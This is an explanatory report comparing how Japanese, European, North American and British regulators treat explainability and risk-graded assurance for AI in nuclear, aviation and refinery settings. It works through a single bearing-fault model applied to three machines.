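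The most detailed advice for process plants comes from Japan. *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, covers refineries and chemical plants. It is the second edition of a text from November 2020. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) sent it to local authorities with a covering notice, *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021), which the agency describes as advice under the Fire Organization Act.

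The guidelines have some indirect legal force. In 2020 the government revised a notification under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act to make clear that plants may use AI in statutory inspections. According to the Liaison Council, the notification requires plants that do so to consider safety by referring to materials such as the guidelines.

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology. It covers control systems in all kinds of infrastructure and does not override any existing duty.

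### Who should receive an explanation

EASA defines explainability by its recipient. The information should be understandable, reliable and relevant, and should come at the right time and level of detail for the person who needs it. In its second concept paper, EASA separates two kinds of explanation:

- **Development and post-operational explanations** are for the engineers who build the system, the authority that approves it, and the investigators who study it after an event.
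- **Operational explanations** are for the people who use the system's output at work, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff.

For a bearing monitor on an engine, a development explanation could show how much of the score comes from the bearing's fault frequency across thousands of recordings. A maintenance engineer with an aircraft on the ground needs a much shorter explanation, such as which bearing to inspect and what evidence points to it. A specification that requires only "explainability" could be met by the development explanation alone, leaving the engineer with nothing useful.

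EASA's proposal of November 2025 moves some of the concept paper's objectives. According to its slides from that month, an objective on users' interaction with AI moves into explainability, and one on over-reliance moves into human factors. Suppliers will probably have to show separately that users receive an explanation and that they do not accept the system's errors too readily.

The nuclear paper focuses mainly on the reactor operator. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that operators can memorise the logic circuits of conventional controls and readily see when one is not working as expected. They can also compare one measuring channel with another. Operators cannot learn a black-box model's logic in the same way, and may respond by second-guessing every output or by no longer checking any. The regulators suggest features that show how uncertain the model is, and alarms for questionable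 performance. These do not explain why the model gave its output, but they may be more useful than an explanation to an operator deciding whether to believe it.

The regulators also write that it is not currently feasible to interpret transparently how an AI system's output relates to its inputs. That is too sweeping, because their definition of AI covers anything that learns from data to do work that would otherwise need human intelligence. This could include a small decision tree that anyone can follow.

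The Japanese guidelines define users more broadly. Depending on the system's purpose, the Liaison Council counts operators, maintenance engineers, the manager responsible for a piece of equipment, the head of the plant and the company's management as end users. Plant owners also have to account for their safety measures to local communities and the authorities. For this, the council recommends evidence that the company followed a proper process in developing and operating the model. Such evidence addresses local residents' concerns better than a chart of sensor contributions does.

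CISA and its partners advise operators to request outputs with clear documentation of how the system reached its decision. They distinguish explainability, which concerns the reasons for one decision, from transparency, which covers how the whole system works and how its makers developed it. The difference matters in a contract because a supplier could meet a demand for transparency with documents that don't cover individual alerts.

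However, the agencies are not sure that their advice can be followed. They note that explainability tools are designed to help developers, and say it is unclear whether the tools would be adequate for operational technology. Suppliers are offering what EASA calls development explanations to people who need operational ones.

### How the demands grow with the consequences

All these authorities ask for more as the consequences of failure get worse, and as people have less opportunity to correct the model. The nuclear regulators use the two factors to divide AI systems into four groups:

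| | A person decides, with the AI's help | The AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has minimal or no impact on safety** | More freedom in how the plant uses the system | Closer upkeep of the model, because people have less time to step in |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety** | Robust verification of outputs before anyone acts on them | The AI has to work properly, or sturdier systems have to contain its failures |

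A maintenance model can be in the wrong group without anyone noticing. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe a system that studies a turbine's maintenance records and recommends dropping some of the work. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and each shutdown makes a demand on the reactor's protection. If the reactor trips once in two years and the protection fails on one demand in 10,000, an unprotected trip would occur about once in 20,000 years. If less maintenance doubled the number of trips, that would become about once in 10,000 years, even though nobody had connected the model to the protection system. Somebody has to trace the consequences through the plant to find this effect, because an explanation of each recommendation would not reveal it.

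The Japanese guidelines turn the same two factors into a score. The council calls avoiding harm from a model's errors "risk avoidance" and gives it four levels, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1:

| Worst expected result of a wrong output | Output takes effect directly | A person checks the model's judgement | Model only supplies information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, many serious injuries, or direct damage of at least 100 million yen | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
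| Other injuries that need treatment, or at least 10 million yen | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or less than 10 million yen | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The same, but people could easily avoid the harm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A full assessment means working out the SIL of the whole protective system under functional-safety standards. If the model's share is SIL 1, its risk-avoidance level is 1. If its share is SIL 2 or higher, the plant has to change the design, because the council does not allow a learned model to provide that much of the protection. A separate safety mechanism that constantly checks the model and can override it lowers a score of 0.2 or 0.1 by one step.

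The level determines how much work the developers have to do. At 0.1, for example, they record the main causes of possible quality problems. At 0.2 they also analyse those risks across the whole system, and at 1 they add engineering methods such as fault tree analysis.

The middle column is the weak point because a plant can lower its score by adding a person who confirms each judgement, whether or not that person would catch an error. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists accepted more than 40 per cent of the model's wrong outputs. The lower score is justified only if the person has either an explanation they can check or another instrument, and enough time to use it.

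EASA starts with how much authority the system has. Level 1 systems assist people, while Level 2 systems work in teams with people and can make decisions under human oversight. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency explains that it also adjusts how much assurance it expects according to the system's effect on safety, as it does for conventional systems.

US practice on aircraft health monitoring predates the current interest in learned models. In advisory circular AC 29-2C, which covers monitoring systems on helicopters, the Federal Aviation Administration expects stronger evidence the more serious the effect of a wrong reading. This matters most when an operator wants "credit" for a monitor, meaning approval to use it in place of an accepted maintenance practice such as a routine inspection. The applicant can support the request with tests on deliberately damaged parts and with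 parts removed from service. This evidence shows whether the monitor finds real damage, which an explanation cannot do.

CISA and its partners distinguish systems that only make recommendations from those that influence control directly, because problems with direct control can escalate before operators notice. They do not set levels. They advise plants to limit active control by AI without a person involved, and say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

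### One bearing model in three machines

Suppose a supplier sells the same bearing-fault model for a pump in a nuclear plant, an aircraft engine and a refinery pump. The model analyses vibration and identifies which bearing may be faulty. On machines that were not in its training data, it missed 8 of 100 worn bearings. In all three settings, a maintenance engineer receives the result and decides what to do.

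| | Nuclear plant's cooling pump | Aircraft engine | Refinery pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Possible result of a missed fault** | The turbine trips, and then the reactor | The engine fails in flight | Flammable liquid leaks and ignites |
| **Position in the regulator's scheme** | Low impact with a person deciding, unless the plant cuts maintenance because of the model | Level 1, with assurance that depends on the effect on safety | Anything from level 0 to a full assessment, depending on the other protection |
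| **Recipients of explanations** | Operators and maintenance staff, and the regulator that reviews the safety case | The developer and EASA before approval, the maintenance engineer afterwards | The maintenance engineer, and the operator if the warning is short |
| **Independent check** | A second measuring channel | An inspection between flights | A portable vibration sensor |

At the nuclear plant, how thoroughly the model's outputs must be verified depends more on the pump's function than on the model. The table describes a pump that cools the turbine's condenser, like those at Salem. If the same model helped maintain an emergency cooling pump, an undetected error could significantly affect safety, and the plant would need a robust way to verify the model's outputs before acting on them. That includes verifying that the pump is sound when the model raises no alarm.

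Flight crews can do the least with an explanation because they cannot inspect a bearing in flight. After the North Sea helicopter accident, EASA declined to require that crews see a monitor's high readings. The maintenance engineer therefore needs the operational explanation before the next departure.

The refinery's position depends on what else protects people. If a fire could seriously injure one or two workers but not kill or disable anyone, a model that only supplies information is assigned level 0.2. If the engineers merely confirm the model's judgement, the plant needs a full assessment. If a fire could kill someone, the plant needs a full assessment whatever the model's role. The council lets the plant take into account a separate trip that reliably stops the pump before it leaks. If the plant can then expect no injury and only insignificant damage, the level falls to 0.

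A full assessment might assign the model SIL 1, which allows a protective function to fail on at most one demand in ten. The test does not show that the model meets this limit. The model missed eight in 100, but with so few recordings its true miss rate could be as high as about 14 per cent.

The content of the explanation also depends on how early the warning comes. In one of the council's examples, vibration sensors on an agitator, a machine that mixes liquids in a tank, used to give several weeks' warning. A model that compared the vibration of the bearings with that of the reduction gear gave about four months. In the use case built on this example, separate systems protect the plant, and the model is used only to plan maintenance and purchasing. The council sets no risk-avoidance level for it and asks for a correct judgement on whether parts are deteriorating and an early enough warning.

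In another example, abnormalities become apparent within 20 minutes to a few days, and the model has to output the problem's location, severity and related variables. The council treats errors in this information as a safety matter. The same bearing model could fall under either example. The difference is reasonable, because an engineer with four months can take a vibration spectrum and find the location independently. The council warns that each plant has to assess its own case rather than simply copy an example.

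One text could serve all three engineers up to its last sentence:

> Probable outer-ring fault in the drive-end bearing. The vibration peak at the fault frequency is six times its normal height.

The nuclear plant could add "Compare with the second channel before changing the test schedule." The airline could add "Inspect before the next flight," and the refinery could add "If vibration passes 7.0 mm/s, switch to the standby pump." The supplier can write the first part, but only the operating company knows enough about the consequences to write these instructions.

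### Asking for explainability without a measure

The nuclear, plant-safety and cybersecurity texts agree on many points that have little to do with explanations. All three call for protection that does not depend on the model. The nuclear regulators prefer the simplest technology that will do the job. CISA and its partners want teams trained to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses, and they want timestamped logs of the system's inputs and outputs.

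Regulators and standards bodies disagree about how much testing can prove. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC write that nobody yet has a way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail, and that for most AI systems testing alone cannot give significant assurance. The ISO/IEC report on functional safety is more optimistic, but its confidence limits apply only if conditions in service resemble those in the test. The regulators' caution is justified in a nuclear plant, where faults are rare and conditions can change.

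When these authorities do ask for explainability, they rarely specify how to measure it. The nuclear regulators recommend building AI from small modules with defined functions, partly because large single models are hard to explain and diagnose, but they give no test of whether a modular design is explainable. The cybersecurity agencies ask for "clear and transparent documentation" without defining "clear" or "transparent". EASA's concept papers set objectives and leave it largely to the applicant to show that an explanation meets them.

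The Japanese guidelines come closest to a measurable requirement. For early signs of abnormality, the Liaison Council wants plants to minimise how often the model misidentifies the location, severity and related variables. This requirement sets no threshold, but the council expects the plant and its supplier to agree numerical targets once trial results are available.

Even here, the wording hides a choice. The general text refers to variables correlated with the abnormality, which concerns the machine. A worked example by the engineering company JGC refers instead to variables that affected the prediction, which concerns the model. If a loose sensor raised the score, that sensor would be the right answer to JGC's version and the wrong answer to the general one. Engineers can check the general version by opening the machine, and JGC's with a removal test. A plant needs both, and could require:

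> The display shall name the correct bearing in at least 45 of 50 confirmed bearing faults. In at least 95 of 100 faulty records, removing the reading that the display names shall change the score more than removing a randomly chosen one.

The numbers are invented, and a plant would set its own. A display could pass both tests and still confuse its reader. The Japanese guidelines don't cover the user interface, and the nuclear regulators ask for an effective interface but don't propose a way to test it. Until a regulator proposes a test, a plant has to run a trial with its own staff to find out whether they understand the display.
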